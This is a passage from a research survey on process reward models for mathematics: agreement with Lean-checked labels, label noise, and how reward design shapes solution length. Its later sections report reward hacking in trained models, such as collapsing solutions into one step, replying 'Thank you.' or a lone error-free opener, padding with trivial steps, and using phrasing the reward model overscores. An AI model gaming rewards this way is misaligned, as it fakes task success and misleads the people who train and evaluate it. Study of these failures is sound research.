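The other is the unfinished proof from an earlier section, whose last step, the nineteenth, only introduces *S* as a name for a sum. The longer-trained model and LeanPRM both marked that step incorrect, while every other judge accepted all nineteen steps.

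A grader should reject this proof, but the judges' instructions don't explain which step to mark. They include the rule about steps after an error but not the rule that the last step of an unfinished proof is incorrect. A model trained on LeanPRM could learn that rule from examples, while the commercial models would have had to guess it. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the cases they don't print to the checker's conventions, such as this one. So the longer-trained model's extra matches on the 26 proofs are mostly evidence that it has learned the labelling rules, not that it is better at mathematics.

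The longer-trained model also mislabelled 12 of the 128 proofs that all four commercial models labelled correctly. The printed example is a proof of an inequality for positive numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. Step 8 claims that a long expression equals a weighted sum of three squares, "as can be checked by expanding both sides". This is false, since for *a* = 1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 3 the left side is 486 and the right side is 436. Lean's algebra tactic failed on the step, and all four commercial models and the PRM800K-trained model flagged it, but the longer-trained model accepted the entire proof.

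### How high could a perfect judge score?

If some labels are wrong, even a perfect judge can't match all of them. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the audits of LeanPRM's labels, Claude Opus 5 found 13 of 30 flagged steps sound in each of the two mathematical error classes it checked, and it disputed 1 of 52 proofs labelled correct. Suppose those rates hold in LeanPRM-Bench, and that a perfect judge marks a step incorrect exactly when the step doesn't follow. The share of proofs it would match is

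$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{17}{30} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{51}{52} \approx 0.77.$$

This calculation relies on three assumptions, none of them safe: that Opus 5 was right in every case it audited, that the two audited classes are typical of all six mathematical classes, and that whenever a flagged step is wrong, it is the first wrong step in the proof.

The ceiling is sensitive to the share of negative labels that are wrong. The confidence interval for that share, 27% to 61%, puts the ceiling between 69% and 86%. If the four unaudited classes, which contain about half of the negative labels, had no wrong labels, the ceiling would be 88%.

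The 26 shared failures also suggest that the 77% ceiling may be too low. That ceiling means about 45 of the 200 proofs have a wrong label. Four accurate judges would all disagree with the benchmark on those 45 proofs, but the commercial models all disagree with it on only 26. Either fewer labels are wrong, or at least one model often agrees with the wrong label. If only those 26 proofs had wrong labels, the ceiling would be 87%.

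Bigger models don't seem to get past the mid-seventies. After training on LeanPRM, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 74.7% and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 75.0%. A ceiling just above that level would explain why doubling the size made little difference, but the short training run, which was the same length for both models, might also explain it.

The calculation is also partly circular. Because Opus 5 was the auditor, the 77% predicts how often Opus 5 itself would agree with the labels. Its actual score was 80.3%. The closeness of the two figures suggests that Opus 5 is fairly consistent, but it doesn't show that its judgements are right.

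Scores between about 72% and 80% therefore can't rank judges by how well they recognize valid steps, because a judge near the ceiling can gain points by matching wrong labels instead of judging those steps correctly. The benchmark is more informative about the weaker judges. Scores of 48% and 60% are well below any plausible ceiling, so those models must be making many real mistakes.

### PRMs that output a score

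Most PRMs in practical use give each step a single score. Kamoi and colleagues focus on this kind because a PRM that writes out its reasoning often costs several times as much to run as the model that wrote the solution. Well-known single-score PRMs include Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, Skywork's PRMs and the PRMs trained on *Math-Shepherd*-style rollout labels. As of early December 2026, no published test seems to compare any of them with machine-checked step labels.

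The first version of the FoVer paper came close to measuring this disagreement. Its four test sets contain 7,642 steps with labels from Z3 or Isabelle, and its experiments include five existing PRMs. But Kamoi and colleagues tested those PRMs only on best-of-5 selection and on ProcessBench, which has human labels. The current version doesn't report results on formal test sets either.

On the human labels in ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had an average AUROC of 95.3%, and a version trained on PRM800K had 92.0%. Skywork's PRM had 78.1%, and two PRMs trained on rollout labels had 73.8% and 75.6%. These PRMs differ so much that a single disagreement rate for PRMs in general would be nearly meaningless, even if somebody measured it.

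FoVer's formal test sets wouldn't be ideal for measuring this disagreement. Their steps are logical formulas and Isabelle code, but existing PRMs were trained on ordinary prose, so a PRM might do badly because the format is unfamiliar.

Some of the dataset's labels are also wrong. In one of its printed examples, the solution calculates a car's speed, which should be 145. Step 2 contains a small multiplication error, and Isabelle rejects the step. Step 3 then gives the speed as 145.2, which is wrong whichever product is used, because the correct product gives 145 and the incorrect one gives about 145.03. Isabelle accepts step 3 and the two steps after it.

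This is probably the weakness of independent checking described earlier, since step 2 contradicts the numbers in the problem and FoVer takes it as a premise when checking step 3. The first version of FoVer used Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that searches for proofs automatically and can use the contradiction to prove step 3. A PRM that gave step 3 a low score would be right, but the audit would count the score as a disagreement.

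LeanPRM-Bench would be a better test, since its proofs are in prose and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have released the labels. Scoring 200 proofs with an existing PRM would take very little compute.

### Rejected steps in solutions with the right answer

In *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that formal tools disproved 39.3% of the steps in language models' solutions that reached the right answer, and 52.4% of the steps in solutions that reached a wrong one. Their method mainly uses logic solvers and executable code, so the labels are machine-checked but mostly don't come from a proof assistant. LeanPRM can't show how often invalid steps occur alongside right answers, because its proofs have no final answers to check.

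In their example of an invalid step, the premises are that Alice scores higher than Bob, Charlie scores lower than Alice, and Diana scores higher than Charlie. The model concludes that Diana scores higher than Bob. This doesn't follow, because Alice could have 90 points, Bob 80, Diana 70 and Charlie 60, which fits all the premises but puts Bob ahead of Diana.

An error rate of 39.3% is hard to believe as a general figure. If each step had that chance of being wrong, independently of the others, only 8% of five-step solutions with a right answer would be free of errors. The true share would be higher because errors tend to cluster. But even on ProcessBench's olympiad-level problems, human annotators found no error in nearly half of the solutions with a right answer.

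Translation errors probably account for some of the rejections. When Cao and colleagues build training data, they have a language model write a formal version of each step and predict its output. If the actual output is clearly different, they discard the formal version instead of counting the step as wrong. In their introduction, where they give the 39.3% figure, they don't say whether they used a similar filter for that count, name the model or give the number of steps.

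The difference between right-answer and wrong-answer solutions is more informative than either rate alone. If translation errors are about equally common in both groups, they raise both rates without changing which is higher. Rejected steps are then only modestly less common in right-answer solutions, at about two in five compared with one in two. Cao and colleagues call this "reward hacking", meaning that models exploit superficial patterns to reach correct answers. The count doesn't establish that, since a model can also reach a right answer despite a bad step by luck or by correcting itself later.

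Cao and colleagues didn't run a PRM on these steps. A PRM that gave a high score to every step in solutions with a correct final answer would disagree with their formal checks on 39.3% of those steps. A PRM that gave low scores to some of the invalid steps would disagree less often, unless it also did so for many valid ones.

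## Why do step scores and machine-checked validity come apart?

A PRM and a proof assistant can disagree about a step even when both work as designed and the step is translated perfectly. The PRM may predict whether the solution will succeed, require less justification than Lean does, respond to the wrong features of the text, or score a larger or smaller piece of the argument than Lean checked. No published study seems to measure how much each cause contributes to the disagreement, and most of the evidence for these causes comes from human labels. But each cause would produce a different pattern of disagreement, so an auditor could test for each one.

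### Scores that forecast the final answer

Suppose a completer writes ten continuations from the sign error in the earlier quadratic problem. Eight correct the mistake and reach the right answer, so the soft rollout label is 0.8. A PRM that learned its labels perfectly would score the step 0.8, even though Lean can refute it.

If the same completer starts from a valid step in a much harder problem and reaches the right answer three times in ten, that step's label is 0.3. No threshold then classifies both steps correctly.

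Hard labels don't solve this. Under the *Math-Shepherd* rule, a step is labeled "correct" if at least one of eight continuations succeeds, so even if the completer corrects the sign error only once in ten attempts, the faulty step has a 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57% chance of passing. A stricter rule would reject more such steps, but also more valid steps on hard problems. When Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold, their PRMs got worse at both picking right answers and finding errors.

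Zhang and colleagues argue that rollout labels turn a PRM partly into a value model, which predicts future success. The clearest evidence comes from 259 olympiad-level ProcessBench solutions that contain an error but reach the right answer. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on two datasets. It identified the error in 1.2% of these solutions when trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s rollout labels, and in 28.2% when trained on PRM800K's human labels. Their released PRM of the same size, trained only on solutions where rollouts and a language-model judge agreed about the location of the error, identified the error in 56.0%. The datasets differ in more than their labels, but a gap this large is hard to explain without the difference in labels.

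Zhang and colleagues also found that several PRMs, including *Math-Shepherd*'s, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. They attribute this to tuning PRMs for best-of-N selection, which rewards attention to the answer. But a PRM that perfectly predicted the chance of reaching the correct answer could show the same pattern without this tuning. A flawed solution can still recover until it states a wrong answer, at which point its chance of success falls to zero.

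#### Attempts to remove the forecast

Later work has tried to get labels closer to validity without human annotation. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared rollout labels from four completers with ProcessBench's human labels. A completer that rarely solves the problem tends to place the first error too early, because it fails even from valid steps. A more capable completer tends to place the error too late on problems it usually solves, because it corrects the first mistake and fails only after several mistakes.

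Their remedy gives soft labels to the steps just before the detected error, dividing each step's rollout score by the completer's success rate on the problem. A valid step with a rollout score of 0.3 gets a label of 1 if the completer solves that problem 30% of the time. The sign error, which has a rollout score of 0.8 on a problem the completer solves 90% of the time, gets a label of 0.89. The division corrects for low scores on valid steps in hard problems, but errors that the completer reliably fixes still get high labels.

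Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) address self-correction directly in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. They compared hard rollout labels with human labels on part of PRM800K's test set and found agreement on between 61% and 66.5% of steps, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. Labels from larger models agreed no more closely with the human ones. They then used a language model to find continuations that explicitly fix the step in question, and counted those as failures. Agreement rose to between 67% and 71%. About three in ten labels still differed from the human ones, so either the language model missed many corrections or self-correction explains only part of the disagreement.

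The filter still raised the trained PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3. In one of the paper's examples, a solution treats 481 as prime while finding the largest prime factor of 10,101. The PRM trained on unfiltered rollout labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100, and the one trained on filtered labels scored it 42.6. Lean can refute the claim that 481 is prime in one line, since 481 = 13 × 37.

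In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) train a PRM without rollouts, using only whether each solution's final answer was right. They assume that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one step is wrong, and at first they took the highest step error probability as the solution's error probability. The model soon learned to score only the complete solution and gave every earlier step a trivial value, so they switched to a weighted average in which steps with higher error probabilities count for more.

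The rule treats a right answer as proof that every step was right, and better averaging can't fix that. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that annotators found errors in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two olympiad-level sets. On hard problems, training with this rule would therefore teach the PRM to accept many invalid steps in solutions that reach the right answer.

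The most promising approach gives errors and corrections separate probabilities. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, have their PRM estimate two numbers for each step: the chance *α* that it breaks reasoning that was sound so far, and the chance *β* that it repairs reasoning that contained an error. If *g* is the probability that the current reasoning has no unresolved error, then

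$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t .$$

Suppose *g* is 1 before the sign error, and the PRM gives that step *α* = 0.9. The score falls to 0.1. If a later step factors the equation again with *α* = 0 and *β* = 0.8, the score rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. The score is therefore low at the wrong step and becomes high only once the solution includes the correction.

Learning *β* is the difficult part because PRM800K's annotators mostly stopped at the first error. Their labels therefore contain little information about repairs, and the model has to learn about repairs mainly from final answers. A solution that reaches the right answer by luck could look like one that fixed its mistake. Gan and colleagues reduce this risk by using answer labels that a language-model judge has filtered.

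Even a perfect model of this kind would disagree with LeanPRM, whose first-error convention marks the correction as incorrect. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposes labelling rules that would suit such a model better. Under these rules, a step is incorrect if it builds on an earlier error, and correct if it fixes the error or starts a new, error-free approach.

An auditor can test whether a PRM is predicting eventual success by sampling continuations from steps that Lean has refuted. If models recover more often from the refuted steps with higher PRM scores, the PRM is predicting success. If the scores are unrelated to the recovery rate, something else must explain why refuted steps score highly.

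### How much justification a step needs

Suppose a problem gives *x* > 0 and *x*² = 3*x*, and a solution divides by *x* to get *x* = 3 without mentioning that *x* must not be zero. Most teachers would accept the step because *x* is positive. Lean's theorem for cancelling a factor requires a proof that the factor isn't zero, so a line that applies the theorem without one fails. If the problem allowed *x* = 0, the step would lose that solution, and both the teacher and Lean should reject it.

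In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues apply a teacher's standard, counting a missing condition or justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. The boundary isn't sharp, since they also list "unwarranted assumptions" as logical errors and encourage annotators to rely on their own expertise. Some of the disputes that led them to discard solutions were probably about whether a gap mattered, so ProcessBench may leave out many of the cases where human and formal standards differ most.

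When a proof in Lean skips a step, a tactic must fill the gap or the check fails, even if the gap is harmless. How much a writer can omit therefore depends on the tactic, which may fill a gap that a teacher would mark down but fail on one that no mathematician would notice.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that this difference explains most of why their LeanPRM-trained model does worse on ProcessBench than the one trained on human labels. If LeanPRM teaches a stricter standard, the model should often flag a true but unjustified step before it reaches the error that the annotators marked. They counted such early flags at three points in a longer training run:

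| Training updates | Flags before the annotators' first error |
| --- | --- |
| 532 | 158 |
| 1,282 | 236 |
| 1,332 | 379 |

ProcessBench has 2,221 flawed solutions, so the last count would be about 17% of them. The rise fits the explanation, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say they "have not tested this directly". Only the last two checkpoints share training data. The larger increase, 143 flags, also came within 50 updates, which could mean that the model became more likely to flag any step, not that it learned a new standard of proof. Some of the flags may imitate LeanPRM's wrong labels, and a few may mark real errors that the annotators missed.

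Lean could help audit the early flags. An auditor could formalize each flagged step twice, first allowing only the reason the solution gives, then allowing any proof from the problem's assumptions. A step that fails the first check and passes the second is true but unjustified. If most early flags are of this kind, the explanation is right. If Lean can refute many of the flagged steps, the annotators missed errors.

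### Reacting to the wrong features of the text

A PRM could also give an invalid step a high score because the step looks like good mathematics. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested this on two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM. They made eight kinds of edits to ProcessBench problems and solutions, mostly with GPT-4o, and compared each solution's score before and after the edit. Four kinds change only the style, by rephrasing a step, adding words, cutting words or reordering a step's contents. The other four should make a good PRM lower its score.

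| Edit | Average change, Qwen | Average change, Skywork |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Style edits changed the scores of nearly all solutions by less than 0.1. Damaging edits often lowered scores little or not at all, and the two PRMs missed different ones. Inserting an assumption often lowered Qwen's score by the full 1 point, but barely changed it for many other solutions. Skywork's scores fell less overall.

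Tiwari and colleagues report conflicting results for unrelated questions. They write that Skywork reliably penalizes them, with score changes clustering around −0.8, while Qwen mostly keeps its high scores. But the averages in their appendix show Qwen's scores changing more. Either way, at least one PRM gives high scores to solutions that answer a different question, but it is unclear which PRM is worse.

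Tiwari and colleagues describe Skywork's score as an estimate of the chance of success, which may explain why Skywork missed some of the edits. In the paper's example of a false assumption, a solution about remainders gains a sentence assuming that *a* and *b* are both greater than 20. If no later step uses that assumption, the answer doesn't change, so there is little reason for the score to fall. Lean, by contrast, would require a proof that *a* and *b* are greater than 20. The same explanation works less well for the unrelated questions. A calculation of how far Jeff walks to work can't give the length of a red rope, so an estimate of success should fall as sharply as an estimate of validity.

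These tests don't establish Tiwari and colleagues' suggestion that current PRMs are mainly "fluency detectors". The edited solutions were all fluent, so the tests can't show how a PRM scores valid reasoning in clumsy prose. A good checker would ignore rephrasing too. Small score changes are also hard to interpret without the original scores, because a flawed solution that already scores near zero can't fall much further.

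A more direct test would compare four versions of each step: valid and fluent, valid and clumsy, invalid and fluent, and invalid and clumsy. Lean would confirm which versions are valid. A PRM that relies on surface cues would score the invalid fluent version higher than the valid clumsy one.

### Steps of different sizes

One LeanPRM proof shows that 2*t* ≤ 1 + *t*² for every real number *t*. It says that (*t* − 1)² is at least 0, expands the square, substitutes the expansion into the inequality, and rearranges. Each of the four sentences has its own tactic. Lean can also prove the whole claim with one:

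```lean
example (t : ℝ) : 2 * t ≤ 1 + t ^ 2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (t - 1)]
```

A PRM would give the prose four scores, while Lean accepts or rejects this version as a whole. If the second sentence expanded the square incorrectly, the PRM might rightly give it a low score, but Lean would still accept the line because the tactic does the algebra without using the prose.

A single written step can also require a long Lean proof. In LeanPRM's proof about 1,985 numbers with small prime factors, the rejected fifth step is one sentence containing an entire induction, and a failure anywhere in its Lean version marks the whole sentence incorrect. The first step of the same proof only announces a style of reasoning, so a PRM and Lean will almost certainly agree on it. Both steps count equally towards a disagreement rate.

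Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues try to keep step sizes even by pairing each sentence with one tactic or one narrow line of Lean. Zheng and colleagues had a similar problem with ordinary prose, because some models break a solution into fragments and others write long paragraphs. They had a language model move the line breaks to make each step logically complete. ProcessBench solutions average five to nine steps, depending on the subset, compared with 14.3 in LeanPRM.

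Where the step boundaries fall can change the disagreement rate a great deal. Suppose a solution has ten sentences, one of them is invalid, and the PRM misses it. The PRM disagrees with Lean on 10% of steps if each sentence is a step, but on 50% if the steps are two five-sentence paragraphs. An auditor can measure this effect by moving the step boundaries and scoring the same text again. The auditor also needs to combine Lean's verdicts to match the new steps, so that a paragraph passes only if every sentence in it does.

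Many step scores also measure more than validity, which is all Lean checks. Ji, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification*, point out that a terse tactic can be valid with almost no explanation, and that a true statement can be useless for the current proof goal. Their reward model therefore gives separate scores for sound reasoning, fit with the current goal and clarity. A PRM that combines all three into one number will sometimes disagree with Lean only because a valid step is badly explained.

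### When a score of promise is enough

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reject the idea that a process reward should mainly measure correctness. A model searching for a solution may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to find its way. They propose rewarding progress, which is a completer's chance of success after the step minus its chance before:

$$\text{progress} = P(\text{success after the step}) - P(\text{success before the step}).$$

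Suppose the completer solves the quadratic problem 90% of the time from the point just before the factoring. The sign error lowers that to 80%, so that step's progress is −0.10. The correct factoring raises it to 95%, for progress of +0.05. The change in success rate identifies the bad step, which the raw score of 0.8 did not. This method fails if the completer is too strong. A completer that recovers from every error succeeds equally often after either step, so both steps get zero progress. Setlur and colleagues therefore advise against using a very capable completer.

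In their experiments, search guided by progress was over 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an outcome reward model, and 1.5 to 5 times more compute-efficient. This shows that a score can be useful without certifying that a step is valid, but not that progress guides search better than validity would. Progress and validity also differ by design, since a valid but pointless step, such as squaring both sides, can make zero or negative progress.

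A good defence of PRMs used for search is that, if a PRM is meant to forecast success, Lean's rejection of a high-scoring step doesn't prove the PRM wrong. A fair test would check whether steps scored 0.8 lead to right answers about 80% of the time when the intended completer finishes the solution. If something checks the result at the end of the search, a poor forecast also does limited damage, because it mainly wastes computation.

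The defence fails when someone treats the score as a guarantee that the step is valid. The sign error scored 0.8 because eight of ten continuations corrected it, but a finished solution has only one continuation, which may not correct it. A teacher who takes 0.8 to mean "probably correct" would accept the error. The risk is greater for proofs because they have no final answer to compare with a reference, so an invalid step may not be checked later.

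Users can't tell from the name "process reward model" whether a score predicts success or judges steps. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes in a footnote that researchers sometimes use the name for models that predict success. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem in their Lean setting by using the score only to choose which candidate steps to check first, and Lean determines which ones to accept.

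## How do process rewards come to favour shorter solutions?

Training a model on a PRM's scores can change how much the model writes. A *brevity reward* is any training reward that is higher for responses with fewer steps or fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Some researchers design such rewards to save computation. Others create them by accident, through the rule they use to combine the step scores or the baseline they subtract from those scores during training.

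### How the combining rule affects length

Suppose a PRM gives every step of a solution a score of 0.95. The solution's overall score then depends on the number of steps and the rule for combining their scores.

| Rule | 5 steps | 20 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 4.75 | 19 |

The product falls because every step carries the same 5% risk, however small the step is. The lower product is reasonable if the longer solution makes four times as many risky claims. But if the writer only split each of the five steps into four pieces, a PRM that estimated probabilities correctly would give each piece about 0.987, and the product would stay at 0.77. If the PRM doesn't adjust for step size, the solution scores lower just because it has more line breaks.

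The minimum stays the same in the table only because all the scores are equal. Real scores vary, and an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. If a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 2% of valid steps, and these errors are independent, a flawless solution has a 10% chance of containing such a step if it has five steps and a 33% chance if it has twenty.

A recheck step tests a result the solution has already derived. If a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, a recheck can at best leave that score unchanged. Even if the recheck exposes an earlier mistake and the solution corrects it, the mistake's low score still sets the minimum.

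A sum of positive scores instead favours longer solutions, since each extra step adds to the total even if it repeats the one before. Which length is favoured depends on where the scale has its zero. The logarithm of the product is also a sum, but each term is zero or negative, so extra steps can never raise it.

### How a model came to write one very long step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) ran into both problems in *Stop Summation*. They trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K and used it as the reward when training three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 competition problems. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with its own reward plus all later rewards. With this sum, training collapsed by update 25. By update 80, the 7-billion-parameter maths model averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, down from 39.5% before training.

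The PRM gave positive rewards to steps that planned a solution and negative rewards to wrong calculations, so the model learned to plan without calculating. In one printed response, the model writes seven steps stating which identities to apply and which terms to combine, without working out a number in any of them.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum. If *w* is the step with the lowest reward, the credit for step *t* is

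$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w\\ 0 & t > w.\end{cases}$$

The worst step and everything before it share the lowest reward, and later steps get none, so the total reward no longer grows with the number of steps. The maths model trained this way averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model trained only on whether its final answers were right.

Length can still affect the reward through the baseline. This is the expected reward that training subtracts from the actual one, often the average for other responses to the same problem. The difference is the *advantage*. One baseline that Cheng and colleagues tried subtracts the other responses' average *step* reward from every step. Ignoring any reward for the final answer, the advantage at the start of a response with *n* steps and total reward *R* is then

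$$A = R - n\,b,$$

where *b* is that average. Suppose *R* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.1. A one-step response gets +0.7, an eight-step response gets 0, and a sixteen-step response gets −0.8, although all three earned the same reward. (If *b* were negative, extra steps would help instead.)

The model responded by putting its whole solution into one step. The training code started a new step at every blank line, so the model only had to stop leaving blank lines. In the printed example, a triangle has two sides of length 34 and a base of 32, and the problem asks for the median to the base, which is 30. The response places the corners at coordinates that make one of the equal sides 32, and concludes that the median is √545, about 23.3. The solution isn't short, but it counts as one step, so the PRM can give it only a single score and can't identify where it goes wrong. Switching to a baseline that doesn't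 depend on the number of steps removed this incentive.

### How a PRM can reward almost no text

Cheng and colleagues trained a model on PRM scores alone, and even with the minimum and the better baseline, it eventually stopped doing mathematics. From about update 270, its PRM reward rose while its accuracy fell sharply. Typical responses in such failures were "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Step scores don't depend on later steps, so a harmless first sentence scores well even if no solution follows. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised the average to 53.3%.

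Tiwari and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, using the lowest step score as the only reward. Within 100 updates, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy dropped to 0%. The trained model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step.", which gets a high lowest-step score because it contains no error.

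They also trained the model with one of Skywork's PRMs and used the last step's score. This time the model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never got above about 4%. The two runs differ in both the PRM and the rule for combining step scores, so they don't show which one led to the short answers.

Skywork's high scores for the trained model are partly due to wording. On AIME 2025 problems, the trained model's solutions averaged 0.641, compared with 0.246 for the original model's. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics, the average fell to 0.472, which means about 43% of the gain came from phrasing. Rephrasing had barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions in their earlier tests, so the model seems to have learned unusual phrasings that the PRM scores too highly.

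This is a harsh test because such a small model had little chance of solving AIME problems. A stronger model might have earned reward more easily by reasoning better.

### How models merge and split steps

The reinforcement learning experiments in *ScalePRM* produced errors in both directions. The PRM labels each step and then gives the whole solution a verdict *y* of 1 or 0. None of the rewards uses a reference answer.

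One reward, which the paper took from earlier work, divides by the number of steps. Step *k* of a solution with *K* steps gets

$$r_k = \frac{c_k}{K}, \qquad c_k = +1 \text{ if correct},\ -1 \text{ if incorrect.}$$

If every step is correct, these rewards add up to 1 for any *K*. But training subtracts the average μ of all the step rewards in the group and divides by their standard deviation σ. The advantage at the start of a fully correct solution becomes (1 − *K*μ)/σ, which has the same form as *R* − *nb* above. Fewer steps again give a higher advantage, and the model learned to put its whole solution into one step. The PRM usually marked the first part of that text correct, which was enough to earn the step reward.

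This step advantage had a weight of only 0.2, and the advantage from the verdict had a weight of 0.8. Even a small term can change the format of solutions if the model can increase that term without doing better mathematics.

Another reward in *ScalePRM* pays for the share of correct steps:

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where *k* of the *n* steps are correct. A five-step solution with one mistake gets 0.32 from the first term. If the model adds fifteen trivial correct steps, it gets 0.38. The model learned to do this. Early in training it solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps, and later it took 39, including "First, we need to understand the problem and the notation used."

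The 39-step solution also contains a false step, which lists the divisors of 56 greater than 16 as 14, 28 and 56. Two steps later the solution rules out 14 for another reason, so its answer is right. If the PRM caught the false step, the penalty would be only 0.4/39, or about 0.01. Padding a solution therefore reduces the penalty for each mistake.

*ScalePRM* also tested a reward that applies a solution's advantage only to steps whose labels agree with it. For example, a correct step in a rejected solution gets no penalty. Without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew longer under this reward too, because the PRM detected few of the errors in long solutions.

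### How a learned conciseness score works

Other researchers shorten solutions on purpose. In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to score conciseness. They started with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, and had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write a concise and a redundant version of each. Another Qwen model of the same size scored the versions from 0.1 to 1. The researchers kept only concise versions with high scores and redundant versions with low ones, which left 65,878 training examples.

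Their training reward is

$$\hat R = R\,[\,1 + \alpha\,c\,(s + d)\,].$$

Here *R* is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, *c* is the conciseness score, and α sets the strength of the bonus. During training, *s* shrinks from 1 to about 0.37. *d* is *e* raised to the share of sampled answers that were right, so conciseness counts for more on easy problems. If α = 1 and the model solves a problem half the time at the start of training, a right answer gets a reward of about 3.4 with a conciseness score of 0.9 and 1.8 with a score of 0.3, while a wrong answer gets 0.

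Multiplying by *R* matters most when every sampled answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues compare their reward with one used to train the Kimi 1.5 model, which adds a length term instead. That term gives short right answers a bonus and penalizes long answers, whether right or wrong. If all the attempts at a hard problem fail, the shorter failures still get the higher reward, so the model learns to give up sooner. Under the multiplied reward, all the failures get zero and the model learns nothing from them. But when every answer is right, the conciseness score alone still decides which solutions the model learns to imitate.

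| Reward for Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer only | 39.3% | 745 |
| Plus Kimi's length term | 35.9% | 424 |
| Plus a cosine-shaped length term | 33.7% | 463 |
| With the conciseness score | 42.5% | 597 |

The higher average comes from gains on AMC-23, a small set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of science questions. On the larger mathematics sets, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 76.0% on MATH-500 and from 39.2% to 37.7% on OlympiadBench. It is safer to conclude that the learned score shortened solutions by a fifth with little loss of accuracy.

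The added length terms can fail much more severely. Llama 3.1 8B trained with the cosine-shaped term averaged nine tokens per response, barely enough to state an answer. Its accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 15.9% when trained on right answers alone.

The conciseness score measures repetition, relevance and length, not validity. The scoring prompt lists "additional confirmation or verification" as one reason for a low score.

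### What happens when the reward counts paragraphs

Wu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Length*, penalize steps and not tokens. Their method, Step Pruner, counts each paragraph as a step. For each problem it samples four responses and finds *S\**, the fewest paragraphs in any response with a right answer. A response with *S* paragraphs then gets

$$\text{reward} = R - 0.01\,\max(0,\,S - S^*),$$

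where *R* is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the shortest right response has 10 paragraphs, one with 30 gets 0.8. A wrong response gets no bonus for being short, and training skips the problem if all four responses are wrong.

A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 kept most of its accuracy while producing far less text. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.0% while its average response shrank from 4,053 tokens to 1,353. On AIME 2024, it solved one fewer of the 30 problems and used 70% fewer tokens.

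At first, the model removed paragraphs and its responses got shorter. Later it merged several steps into one paragraph, so the paragraph count kept falling while the total length levelled off. This is the same blank-line trick as before, although here the reward was designed to target paragraphs. Wu and colleagues end training once responses stop getting shorter. With a penalty ten times as strong, the model merged paragraphs early and its final responses were longer.

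To justify using paragraphs, they had Gemini 2.5 count the reasoning steps in 2,000 responses and found that the counts had a correlation of 0.661 with the number of paragraphs. This correlation is only moderate, and the prompt may have inflated it, because they told Gemini how the paragraphs were separated and that even short ones should count.

Wu and colleagues also tried penalizing tokens rather than paragraphs. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 64.2%, and responses averaged 598 tokens. They conclude that direct length penalties can harm a model, but the two penalties weren't equally strong. At 0.001 per token, 1,000 tokens cancel the entire reward for a right answer, whereas it takes 100 extra paragraphs to cancel it under the paragraph penalty. A fair comparison would adjust the penalties until both models wrote about the same amount.

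### How stepwise penalization chooses what to cut

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, aim the penalty at the steps that contribute least to the answer. They divide a response into chunks of about 350 tokens and call each chunk a step. After each one, they measure how probable the model considers the correct answer *a\**:

$$\ell_k = \frac{1}{|a^*|}\log p(a^* \mid \text{problem}, s_1,\dots,s_k).$$

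A step earns a progress reward Δ only if it raises this value above its previous maximum:

$$\Delta_k = \max\Bigl(0,\ \ell_k - \max_{j<k}\ell_j\Bigr).$$

The length penalty depends on how far the response's length *L* exceeds a target, which is the median length of the right responses to that problem:

$$P = \lambda\,\frac{L - L_{\text{target}}}{L_{\text{target}}}.$$

There is no penalty below the target. Above it, step *k* gets the reward

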